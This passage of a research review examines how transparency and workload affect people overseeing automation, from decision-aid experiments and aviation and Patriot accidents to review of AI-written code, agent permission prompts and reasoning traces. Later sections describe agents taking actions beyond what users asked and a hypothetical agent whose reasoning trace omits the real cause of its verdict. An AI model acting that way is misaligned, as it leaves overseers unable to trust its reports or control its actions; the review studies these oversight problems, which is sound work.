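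Much of the evidence fits the idea that transparency helps when the information is relevant. The egg explanations and RoboLeader's reasons both helped people decide what to do, while the aviators' panel had little to do with their main tasks. But it is easy to call information irrelevant after it has failed to help, so an experimenter would have to decide beforehand what counts as relevant, for instance any fact that could change a well-informed operator's choice. RoboLeader's timestamp was relevant by that standard, because old information may be wrong, but it still did harm. Operators probably also need to be able to act on what they read.

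One possible explanation for the overload is where the extra information appears on the screen. The aviators' extra panel was separate from their tasks, as were the extra displays in the third nuclear study. The ultrasound experiment counts somewhat against this explanation, since the AI marked the tumour directly on the image and stress still rose. Placing information where people are already looking may save them from searching for it, but they still have to interpret it.

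**Amount of text.** Chakraborty and colleagues randomly assigned people to explanations in the form of a chart, rules or text, all with similar content, and found no significant difference in success or number of attempts. Ratings of effort fell significantly with the chart and the rules but not with the text, which is a weak hint that text takes more work. With 71 people per format, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.47 standard deviations between two formats, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. It also didn't compare short and long versions of the same text. Clinicians in the ultrasound experiment got more information at each stage without a significant rise in mental demand, so length alone probably doesn't explain the results.

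The egg cookers had one task, while the aviators had four. If people can read a display only when they have spare capacity, the same display could help the egg cookers and burden the aviators. The vehicle experiments tested this directly, using time limits and a concurrent task. Participants under load still did better with transparency overall, but people with less attention control gained nothing from it.

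These results suggest that a lack of capacity can remove the benefit of a useful display, but they don't show that it turns the display into a burden. The aviators may have been under a much heavier load than the students in the vehicle task. Since the aviators did all four tasks in every session, their experiment can't show whether the panel would have been harmless with only one or two tasks.

A follow-up study could keep the aviators' tasks and compare three panels of the same size: the workload graph, a graph of something unrelated to the mission, and a list of failed fuel pumps. Each panel could appear in a separate area or next to the task it concerns, and aviators could use it while doing two tasks or four. If the unrelated graph raised workload as much as the workload graph did, the extra workload would come from having another moving display to watch. If the list of failed pumps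 lowered workload with two tasks but raised it with four, relevant information would help or harm depending on how busy the aviator was.

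## Have opacity and overload been found together in real accidents and workplaces?

Official investigators have described crews who had little time and could see little of what their automation was doing. Two well-documented cases are the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 and the shootdowns of friendly aircraft by Patriot missiles in 2003. In both cases, the automation followed rules that engineers wrote and did not use machine learning.

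### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a flight-control function that lowers the plane's nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. Boeing added it because the 737 MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that the original version acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and one of two sensors showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

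The RoboLeader convoy aid made recommendations, but MCAS acted directly, so the crew had to notice, work out what was happening and override it. The head of Indonesia's accident investigation committee said that the flight manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS", according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. The first officer asked air traffic control for the plane's altitude and speed on radar. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. It later pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but the last few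 only partly. All 189 people on board died.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise such a failure and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim. When pilots assessed the hazard in a simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but didn't simulate the sensor fault, so the pilots didn't experience the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude alerts. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several alerts would affect pilots' responses.

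A single faulty sensor therefore activated MCAS and also set off alerts about other things. None of the alerts that the NTSB lists identifies MCAS or the sensor as the cause. Each one added to the crew's work and drew their attention to a symptom.

The evidence on workload is less direct. The NTSB writes that multiple alerts can increase pilots' workload, and cites research in which competing alerts exceeded people's mental resources. But the NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports, and nobody measured the crews' workload. Its chairman stressed that the report does not analyse the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*.

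Indonesia's final report went further, finding that the crew could not effectively manage the alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the radio calls, as quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. The investigators attributed this partly to the difficulty of the situation and partly to the crew's manual flying, communication and use of checklists, where instructors had seen weaknesses before. They established that the crew had no documentation of MCAS and faced heavy demands, but how far those demands exceeded the crew's capacity has to be inferred from what the crew did.

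### The flight that survived the same fault

The plane's previous flight is the nearest thing to a comparison case. A different crew faced the same sensor error, shaking column and disagreement between instruments. After MCAS had acted several times, the captain disconnected the electric trim with two cutout switches. He turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and disconnected it again. The crew flew the rest of the way with manual trim and landed safely.

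That captain had no explanation of MCAS either, but he found out which switches stopped the problem through a brief experiment. Opacity and multiple alerts did not make a crash inevitable. One pair of flights can't show what saved the first crew, though, because the flights may have differed in more than one way. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, the first crew didn't report the runaway trim, so the next crew didn't know about it.

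The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, happened after pilots had received more information. Four months earlier, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered an addition to the flight manual. The addition described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the plane was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact, the data suggest the electric trim was on again. MCAS then activated again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

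This isn't a clean test of transparency, because the two sensors differed by 59 degrees this time and the crew also received a master caution alert. The new text was mainly a procedure, which pilots can follow without understanding the system well. Still, a correct procedure in the manual was not enough to prevent the crash.

The NTSB saw a similar problem in the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447. French investigators found that the failure messages, which appeared one after another, didn't help the crew quickly diagnose blocked airspeed probes. The pilots had plenty of information about separate failures but no message that connected them.

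### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army air defence system. On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first incident. Patriot's computer classified tracks partly by flight profile and partly by whether they answered an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) signal. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered many models from around the world. The Tornado met them when it began its descent. Its IFF system had a fault its crew didn't know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition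 aircraft used.

The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. In the SAT model's terms, they had level 1 information but not the reasoning behind it. The British summary doesn't mention any display of how closely the track matched the criteria, or how many friendly aircraft might also match them. The crew also lacked evidence from elsewhere. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery. The inquiry thought a better picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

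According to the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two times may be measured from different moments, but the inquiry's is probably more reliable, because the inquiry investigated the incident and Hawley mentions his figure only in passing. In either case, waiting might have helped, because the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

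But the crew had little reason to wait. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training did not focus on recognising false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that a US investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and were not negligent.

The British inquiry named eight areas that contributed to the accident, including the classification criteria, training, communications and the aircraft's IFF, but not high workload. The Tornado case is therefore good evidence that the crew had a short deadline and lacked information, but not that they had too many tasks.

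### What crews knew about Patriot's errors

Patriot crews also didn't know how often the system was wrong. Operational tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that operators were never taught this in training. Under the cost-benefit account of checking, an operator who believes the system never mistakes aircraft for missiles has no reason to check, even with plenty of time and a clear display.

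Hawley describes the result as automation bias and traces it to decisions that designers and trainers had made years earlier. His team reached this view in 2004 by reading inquiry documents, interviewing people who knew the system and watching Patriot training. It is a well-informed interpretation, not a measurement of what the crews were thinking in 2003. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training mainly on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills operators needed to keep track of everything in the air, which may be another cause.

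In the F/A-18 case, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the plane for a missile. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The official summary did not explain why they made this mistake, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

Agreement between batteries is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each one mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. If their errors are unrelated, both will misidentify the same aircraft only once in a million. If they share software and always make the same errors, both will be wrong once in 1,000, and the second report adds nothing. An operator who can't see how each battery reached its conclusion can't tell which situation applies.

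The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, pointed out how rare real targets were. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles. The two mistaken engagements brought the total to 11, so 18% of the targets that crews fired at were friendly, even though there was only one mistaken engagement for every 20,500 sorties. The classification error rate may have been higher, because the number of engagements leaves out any mistakes that crews caught.

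The board added that it often had too little data to determine the exact causes. Early outside explanations were even less reliable. In 2003, the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* called broken IFF transponders an unlikely explanation because there had been three separate incidents. The British inquiry later concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed.

In a more recent shootdown with some of the same features, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea in December 2024, hitting one and missing the other. Its team had misidentified a friendly jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The navy's investigation, released a year later, found that the commanding officer had low situation awareness, and Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also reports rushed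 training and failed equipment. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* connects the incident to the stress of Red Sea deployments, drawing on its own earlier analysis. These accounts don't attribute the mistake to an AI model that the crew couldn't understand, so the case provides little evidence about opaque AI.

### Why accidents can't show how much each factor contributed

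Investigators study operations that went wrong. To find out how much a factor raises the risk, they would also need to know how often it was present when nothing went wrong.

Suppose ten of 10,000 operations end in accidents, and investigators find both opacity and overload in nine of the ten. The table shows two situations that would produce this result.

| | Both factors in 9,000 operations | Both factors in 1,000 operations |
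|---|---|---|
| Accident rate with both factors | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Accident rate in other operations | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| How many times higher the risk is with both | 1 | 81 |

The accident files look the same in both situations, but in the first one the two factors make no difference.

The Patriot crews who intercepted nine ballistic missiles used the same kind of system as the crews in the two shootdowns, and their training also emphasised trusting it. None of those missiles caused damage. Investigators who looked only at the two shootdowns would see the harm from trusting the system but not the benefit.

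Separating the effects of opacity and overload would require operations with only one of them, which even a good set of comparison cases might not include. On the 737 MAX, the same sensor fault activated MCAS, an undocumented function, and set off the alerts. Boeing's simulator tests came closest to showing the effect of MCAS without the other alerts, but the pilots in those tests were assessing a hazard and probably expected something to go wrong.

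It may also make no sense to ask how much each factor contributed. The Indonesian investigators listed nine factors in the Lion Air crash. Malaysiakini reports that one of the investigators, Nurcahyo Utomo, said that if any one of the nine had been absent, "maybe" the accident would not have happened. If he is right, removing any single factor would have prevented the accident, so the blame can't be divided into nine shares that add up to 100%. The same is true of the deadline model, in which the operator misses the error only when opacity and high load are both present. Utomo's claim remains uncertain, though, because nobody can rerun the flight to test it.

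Researchers could get closer to an answer by having crews fly a simulator with the same sensor fault, briefing only some of them on MCAS and switching off the other alerts for some. The NTSB recommended more generally that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about how pilots respond to failures, especially those that set off several alerts.

### Alarms in hospitals and security centres

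Alarm counts avoid part of the selection problem because they include days when nothing goes wrong. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) collects figures from hospitals and from security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks on computer networks.

| | Hospitals | Security operations centres |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alarms | Up to 350 per intensive care bed per day | 4,484 per team per day on average |
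| False or invalid alarms | 85% to 99.4% | 83% |
| Alarms that staff can't deal with | Not given | 67% |

These figures are second-hand, and the hospital figures come from two different publications. The security figures come from Vectra AI, a vendor with an interest in showing that existing tools overwhelm analysts, and they don't separate machine-learning alerts from those based on simple rules.

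At 350 alarms a day, a bed produces one about every four minutes. If a nurse spent 30 seconds on each, that bed alone would take nearly three hours a day. Between two and 53 of the 350 alarms would be real, depending on which invalid rate applies. The National Academies committee notes that people are most likely to miss rare and unexpected events, and a real alarm would be such an event on a ward at the low end of that range.

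The earlier inequality for blanket rules implies that when 15% of alarms are real, answering them all does less harm than ignoring them all if missing a real one is at least six times as harmful as a needless response. When only 0.6% are real, missing one has to be about 166 times as harmful. Missing a cardiac arrest is easily harmful enough to meet both thresholds. But a needless response also takes a nurse away from other patients, so it does more harm as workload rises, and at some point nurses don't have time to answer every alarm.

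Conklin and colleagues cite studies in which frequent false alarms slowed responses to real events, but don't say by how much. This fits the laboratory finding by Manzey and colleagues that people leave many alarms unanswered when half or fewer are correct.

The figures are better evidence of overload than of opacity, because they don't show whether staff could see why an alarm had gone off. A bedside monitor may well display the reason for an alarm, such as low blood oxygen, but the nurse still has to check the patient to see whether the sensor has slipped off.

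The security figures do suggest how much a useful reason could help. If 17% of 4,484 alerts are real, a team receives about 760 real alerts a day, and it can deal with about 1,480 alerts in total. A team that could recognise the real ones at a glance would have time for all of them, while a team that picked alerts at random would deal with about 250 and miss 510. This assumes that every alert takes equally long, and no real team would sort perfectly or pick at random. But the comparison shows that overload does much more damage when analysts can't tell which alerts are real.

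Knowing why alerts occur can also lead analysts to dismiss them too readily. Conklin and colleagues cite research in which security analysts learned to ignore whole classes of alerts because harmless local activity usually explained them. If an attacker's activity sets off the same kind of alert, the same explanation will seem to fit, and an analyst with thousands of other alerts waiting will probably not look further.

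## What happens when people must check language models and AI agents?

The convoy and vehicle aids gave operators a recommendation with, at most, a few lines of text or a graph. A language model, an AI system that generates text, can write pages of reasoning before it answers. An AI agent, which uses a language model to run commands, edit files or send messages, can do more work in an hour than its operator can inspect. Operators may therefore have too much to read and still not know why the system acted as it did.

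### More code than people can review

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague reviews before someone merges them into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

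By the end, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company's total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but its reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
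| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were 310 after it. The number that received a written comment from a reviewer rose from 39 to about 65, but there were also 1.5 times as many reviewers. That is about 43 for the original number of reviewers, so each reviewer seems to have written about as many substantive reviews as before. The number of pull requests with no human review rose from 11 to about 99.

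This could be because people can carefully review only so much code, but He and colleagues didn't measure workload. Reviewers may have decided that many changes were safe, and someone who approves without commenting may still have read the code carefully. The company also began approving some pull requests automatically.

Reviewers treated code labelled as AI-written at least as strictly as other code. After adjusting for size, pull requests with this label received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

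### What flat merge and revert rates show

Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, falling from 91% to 85%. The share that undid an earlier change (reverts) also stayed roughly flat. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The merge rate is weak evidence because reviewers help decide what gets merged. If they become more lenient, bad changes get through and the merge rate stays high. Reverts are more informative, since developers may have to undo a bad change later, but the revert rate can stay nearly flat while review gets worse.

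Suppose 100 of every 1,000 pull requests contain a defect, and a reviewer who writes a comment finds the defect half the time. About 80 defects get through if reviewers comment on 39% of pull requests, and about 90 if they comment on 21%. If developers revert one in ten of the defective changes that get through, reverts rise from eight to nine per 1,000 pull requests, which would be easy to miss. Because the company now merges about three times as much code, the total number of defects that get through more than triples.

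Developers also fix many defects with a new change instead of a revert, and some defects stay hidden for years. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They found no sign that developers who made AI-written changes were especially likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within one or two weeks.

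The rates may have stayed flat because the automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or because human comments were mostly about style, so losing them let few defects through. But programmers also learn how a product works by reviewing each other's code. If fewer people read the code now, fewer will understand it when something breaks, so overload among reviewers could make the product more opaque to the people responsible for it.

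The company is also an unusual case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target. Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. In these organisations, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests a few prolific contributors account for it.

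*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests combining human and AI work closed without explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that in the median project, almost no pull requests merge without review. Different ways of counting could explain the conflict. For example, if nine projects each review all ten of their pull requests and a tenth project merges 910 without review, 91% of all pull requests go unreviewed, even though the median project reviews every one.

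In projects that skip reviews, developers skip them for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. They may be saving their attention for riskier changes, a sensible response to having too much to read. Fast merging doesn't necessarily mean careless review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones on average, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments.

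### Permission requests

Many agents ask for permission before they act, so operators may face many requests while the agent works. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' use of files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of prompts a session can produce. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for the user to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

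The two groups add up to 111, so at least six reports involved both problems. Researchers have rarely counted something like overload and opacity in the same cases, as they did here. But as with accident files, the counts can't be used to measure how much either problem raises the risk.

Users who approve requests automatically are applying a blanket rule. Unlike the people who ignored alarms, they accept everything, probably because most requests are harmless and refusing them all would stop the work.

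*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how many bad requests people catch. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

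People who judged every action let about 40% of the overreaching ones through, and the model let through about 46%. In the group with rules, about 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead, although these participants saw an average of only 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

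The group with fewer prompts did not catch more, which suggests that the number of prompts was not the main problem. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the groups also differed in other ways. For example, setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Participants may also have welcomed some of the actions that went beyond the request, in which case they would not have seen approving them as a mistake.

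*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that, outside the laboratory, software practitioners vary how closely they watch agents depending on risk, trust and time pressure. It warns that users may repeatedly approve actions out of fatigue rather than preference. A permission system that learns from these approvals could therefore start allowing actions that users never wanted.

A clear prompt may also lack the information the operator needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not be in the action being approved. Suppose an agent asks to read a customer list and, 20 requests later, asks to email a supplier. Each request looks harmless alone. To see the danger, the operator has to remember the first request while judging the second and suspect that the email contains the list. This is much harder for someone who is also doing other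 work.

### Longer reasoning for harder cases

Some language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (Davidson, 2025) compared the length of these traces with the time people take to decide.

The 1,854 participants each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six models judged the same pairs. The choice was easy when one post contained a much more offensive slur than the other. When both contained the same slur, people had to consider other things, such as the topic or the replies, and took 31% longer. The models' traces were 51% to 306% longer.

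Trace length correlated strongly with human decision times across types of case (0.85 to 0.93) but weakly across individual decisions (0.15 to 0.19). It could therefore help a moderation team identify which kinds of posts need human attention, but it is a poor guide to how long a person will need for a particular post.

Conklin and colleagues, who propose showing operators fewer traces when they are busy, cite Davidson's research to support the claim that trace length predicts human review time. But Davidson's participants saw only the posts, not the traces, so Davidson measured how long the decision takes without the AI. Reading a trace could add to that time or replace some of it.

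Reading the traces could take operators a lot of time. The six models averaged between about 300 and 2,100 tokens (words or parts of words) per pair. If four tokens make three words and a person reads 240 words a minute, the shortest average takes about a minute to read and the longest about six and a half. Traces grow faster than human decision times as cases get harder, so operators who read everything would fall furthest behind on the hardest cases.

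### When a trace leaves out the real reason

A trace can sound sensible without showing why the model gave its answer, which makes reading it harder to justify.

Suppose an AI agent in a security operations centre investigates an alert about a command that copied a folder to another server. The ticket includes a note from an earlier analyst: "Probably the backup job again." The agent concludes that the activity is harmless. In its trace, it writes that the server is internal, the account belongs to the IT department and the copying happened during scheduled maintenance. All three statements are true, but the agent doesn't mention the note.

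A researcher then deletes the note and changes nothing else. Because a model can give different answers to the same question, the researcher runs each version 20 times. With the note, the agent labels the activity harmless 18 times. Without it, the agent does so five times and recommends escalating the alert in the other 15 runs. The note was therefore a major cause of the original answer, although nobody could have learned this from the trace.

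An analyst who reads the trace will probably check the server, the account and the time. Each check succeeds, so the analyst agrees with the agent. But the same facts fit both a backup and a theft by an attacker using a stolen IT account during maintenance. The analyst has spent several minutes confirming them and still doesn't know that the agent relied on a colleague's guess, so the trace has added work without making the agent less opaque.

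An unfaithful trace can still be useful. If it contains a complete mathematical proof, the reader can check the proof and accept the answer, however the model found it. Faithfulness matters more when the written argument is inconclusive, as in the security example, or when the operator wants to know when else the system will go wrong.

Conklin and colleagues say reasoning traces are often unfaithful, citing two papers from 2023 and one from 2025. The 2023 papers predate all six models in Davidson's study, so their error rates may not apply to those models. Neither Conklin and colleagues nor Davidson measured how often current models leave out the real reason for their answers.

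In a partial check by Davidson, three people coded 200 summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning traces. The summaries mentioned the posts' topic in 95% of cases where both posts had the same slur and in 78% where the slurs differed. The stated reasons therefore changed sensibly with the problem, but this would also happen if the model had made up a plausible justification afterwards. Of the three closed models, only Gemini provided even summaries at the time, so an operator may be reading a summary of an incomplete trace.

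The cost-benefit inequality roughly indicates when reading a trace is worthwhile. Suppose the operator believes the system is wrong 20% of the time, and that reading a five-minute trace exposes 70% of errors. Reading is worthwhile only if an error would waste more than 300/(0.2 × 0.7) seconds, or about 36 minutes, of work. If the trace leaves out the real reason and exposes only 30% of errors, the threshold rises to about 83 minutes. Operators can reasonably skip the trace when an error would waste less time than that, so a safeguard that relies on them to read every trace will not work in practice.

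### Analysts in a live security operations centre

People can also use a language model to make other information less opaque. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 security analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months (May 2023 to March 2024). The analysts worked at a cybersecurity company and chose when to use the model.

About 31% of the queries were about computer commands, often phrased as "what does this do", and 22% were requests to write or edit text. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Of the 532 conversations with more than one query, 75% had only two or three. The average answer was 161 words, which takes about 40 seconds to read.

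Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence and want to make the decisions themselves. Analysts may also have asked for fewer verdicts because the model often lacked the information needed to determine whether an alert was serious. It had no access to the company's internal systems, and analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data.

An explanation can also influence an analyst's verdict when the analyst hasn't asked the model for a verdict. When analysts asked what a command did, the model's answers often included warnings about suspicious behaviour and risks. An analyst who asks because the command is unfamiliar may be unable to tell whether the answer is right, like the language model users who skipped checks because they lacked expertise. The low share of requests for verdicts is therefore weak evidence that analysts avoided automation bias.

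The study didn't measure accuracy or speed, so it can't show whether the explanations saved work or improved decisions. One analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it despite apparent errors. A single analyst sent roughly 600 of the queries, but the most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers excluded that person.

These analysts started each exchange themselves and could stop whenever they were busy. An agent that investigates every alert would send them conclusions at its own pace. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports a field study closer to that situation. Over about fourteen months, researchers built an AI companion for a university's security operations centre and studied how analysts used it on live tickets.

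### Which findings about decision aids carry over

Some findings about language models resemble older findings about decision aids. In a controlled experiment with a decision aid, medical students verified prescriptions less when the software helped them. At the company in He and colleagues' study, reviewers commented on a smaller share of the code as AI wrote more of it. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the company changed several things at once.

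Watching an agent may also distract people from other things, as the extra displays may have done in the third nuclear control room study. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research in which people overseeing agents that used on-screen interfaces avoided more of the manipulative designs but focused too narrowly and had a higher cognitive load.

The evidence on time pressure is more limited. The web application study involved current AI tools, but it assumed that time pressure increases reliance without testing it.

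The vehicle experiments mainly found that transparency mostly helps people accept good advice and doesn't protect them from load. These results still need a direct test with reasoning traces, because none of the four studies in this section varied how much of a model's reasoning people saw. Davidson's participants saw no traces, Yan varied the permission system, and the studies by He and Singh observed people at work.

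An experimenter could show some people only a model's answers and others the answers with their traces, and give half of each group a second task. Some of the wrong answers should have a visible mistake in the trace, and others should have a trace that looks sound but omits the real cause. The results might show that traces help people catch only the visible mistakes, and that everyone who reads them has less time for the second task. An organisation could then work out whether its own system makes enough visible mistakes to justify reading the traces.

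## Which ways of presenting an AI system's reasoning suit a busy operator?

Designers can't use the average benefit of transparency to decide which display to build. *Transparent systems, opaque results* notes that research on transparency covers displays as different as the raw data behind the advice, the system's confidence in its judgement, and instructions on how its algorithm works.

A display may make checking easier, make a check more likely to expose an error, or make the operator more willing to check. Most of the tests below used the uninhabited-vehicle task, in which the AI is a conventional decision aid rather than a machine learning model.

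### Reasoning placed next to the task

Placing the reasoning next to the information it concerns should save the operator from searching for it. The nuclear control room studies give this some support, although the kind of automation changed along with the position of the displays.

*Deciphering automation transparency* compares two displays in the vehicle task more cleanly. Two groups of 48 students saw bar graphs of the vehicles' scores. One group saw only the final scores, so they had to redo the arithmetic to check them. The other group also saw a symbol above the bar for each condition the system had counted, and how much the system had added or subtracted for it.

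The fuller graph cut the average time for a correct decision from 19.9 to 15.7 seconds and the workload rating from 59.3 to 52.9 out of 100. The groups didn't differ clearly in accuracy or in how well they spotted faulty information. The symbols therefore seem to have made the same checks quicker.

Students without a graph were faster still, at 14.2 seconds, but unlike the others, they didn't have to judge whether a graph was accurate. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that in most studies, more transparency either shortened decision times or didn't affect them.

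Students had up to 60 seconds per mission and no second task, so the comparison doesn't show whether the fuller graph still helps under high load.

### Details on request

A layered display shows a short version of the reasoning, and shows the rest only if the operator asks. This should save effort on easy cases. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier vehicle experiment in which some people could request information when they needed it, while others had to step through all of it in a fixed order. People who could choose requested the fuller information on 68% of trials. They decided faster and trusted the aid more than the other group, and were about as accurate.

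This is a reason not to make busy operators click through every layer, but it doesn't show that giving details on request is better than showing everything at once.

Tatasciore and colleagues made that comparison in their two 2025 experiments. In the first, students rated each mission's difficulty and chose low or high transparency before seeing the advice. In the second, they started with low transparency and could click for more at any time.

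Students chose the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it loaded instantly and added little clutter. About a fifth of them never chose it. Having the choice made them no more accurate than having either display all the time.

In the first experiment, students chose more detail for missions they rated as harder (5.5 against 3.9 out of 10), but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. However, the advice isn't necessarily wrong on missions that look hard. Someone who opens the details on 41% of missions, with no hint about which advice is wrong, will see them for only about four of every ten wrong recommendations.

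Opening the details more often might not have helped much, because students who always had the fuller display didn't reject more wrong advice either. Tatasciore and colleagues couldn't tell whether students did better on the missions where they opened them, since those missions were probably harder.

The choice itself may take effort. Students in the first experiment reported a higher workload when they could choose, even though that part of the session was half as long as the rest. Workload did not clearly increase in the second experiment, perhaps because an optional button is less of a burden than a choice on every mission. But the two experiments also measured workload differently.

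Neither experiment varied workload. The researchers who tested the cockpit display recommended showing extra information on request, but they didn't test that arrangement either.

### Confidence ratings

A confidence rating takes little time to read and could show a busy operator which advice to check. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a test with 131 students, about half of whom saw each of the Recommender's recommendations labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant 60% and 90% confidence, and the labels were accurate.

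On average, students given confidence ratings didn't differ significantly from students without them in accuracy, decision time, workload, trust or perceived usability, but they did respond to the ratings.

| | "Somewhat" confident | "Highly" confident |
|---|---|---|
| Share of advice that was right | 60% | 90% |
| Hit rate | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Response bias (*c*) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
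| Best response bias if all mistakes are equally harmful | −0.22 | −1.22 |

The last row, calculated from the standard signal detection model and the students' average sensitivity, suggests that they leaned towards agreeing with the advice by about the right amount when confidence was low, but by too little when it was high. They were right on about 88% of the high-confidence missions, and would have reached 90% by accepting all of the advice. With the best response bias, they would have reached about 92%, but caught only 37% of the errors in the advice instead of 64%. Their caution would be sensible if misuse did much more harm than disuse.

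The researchers found no greater accuracy benefit from high transparency when the Recommender's confidence was low. They had thought there might be one, because low confidence could lead people to study its reasoning more closely. Students took longer and reported a higher workload on those missions, but they were not significantly better at telling right advice from wrong. The confidence ratings mainly changed how readily they agreed with the Recommender.

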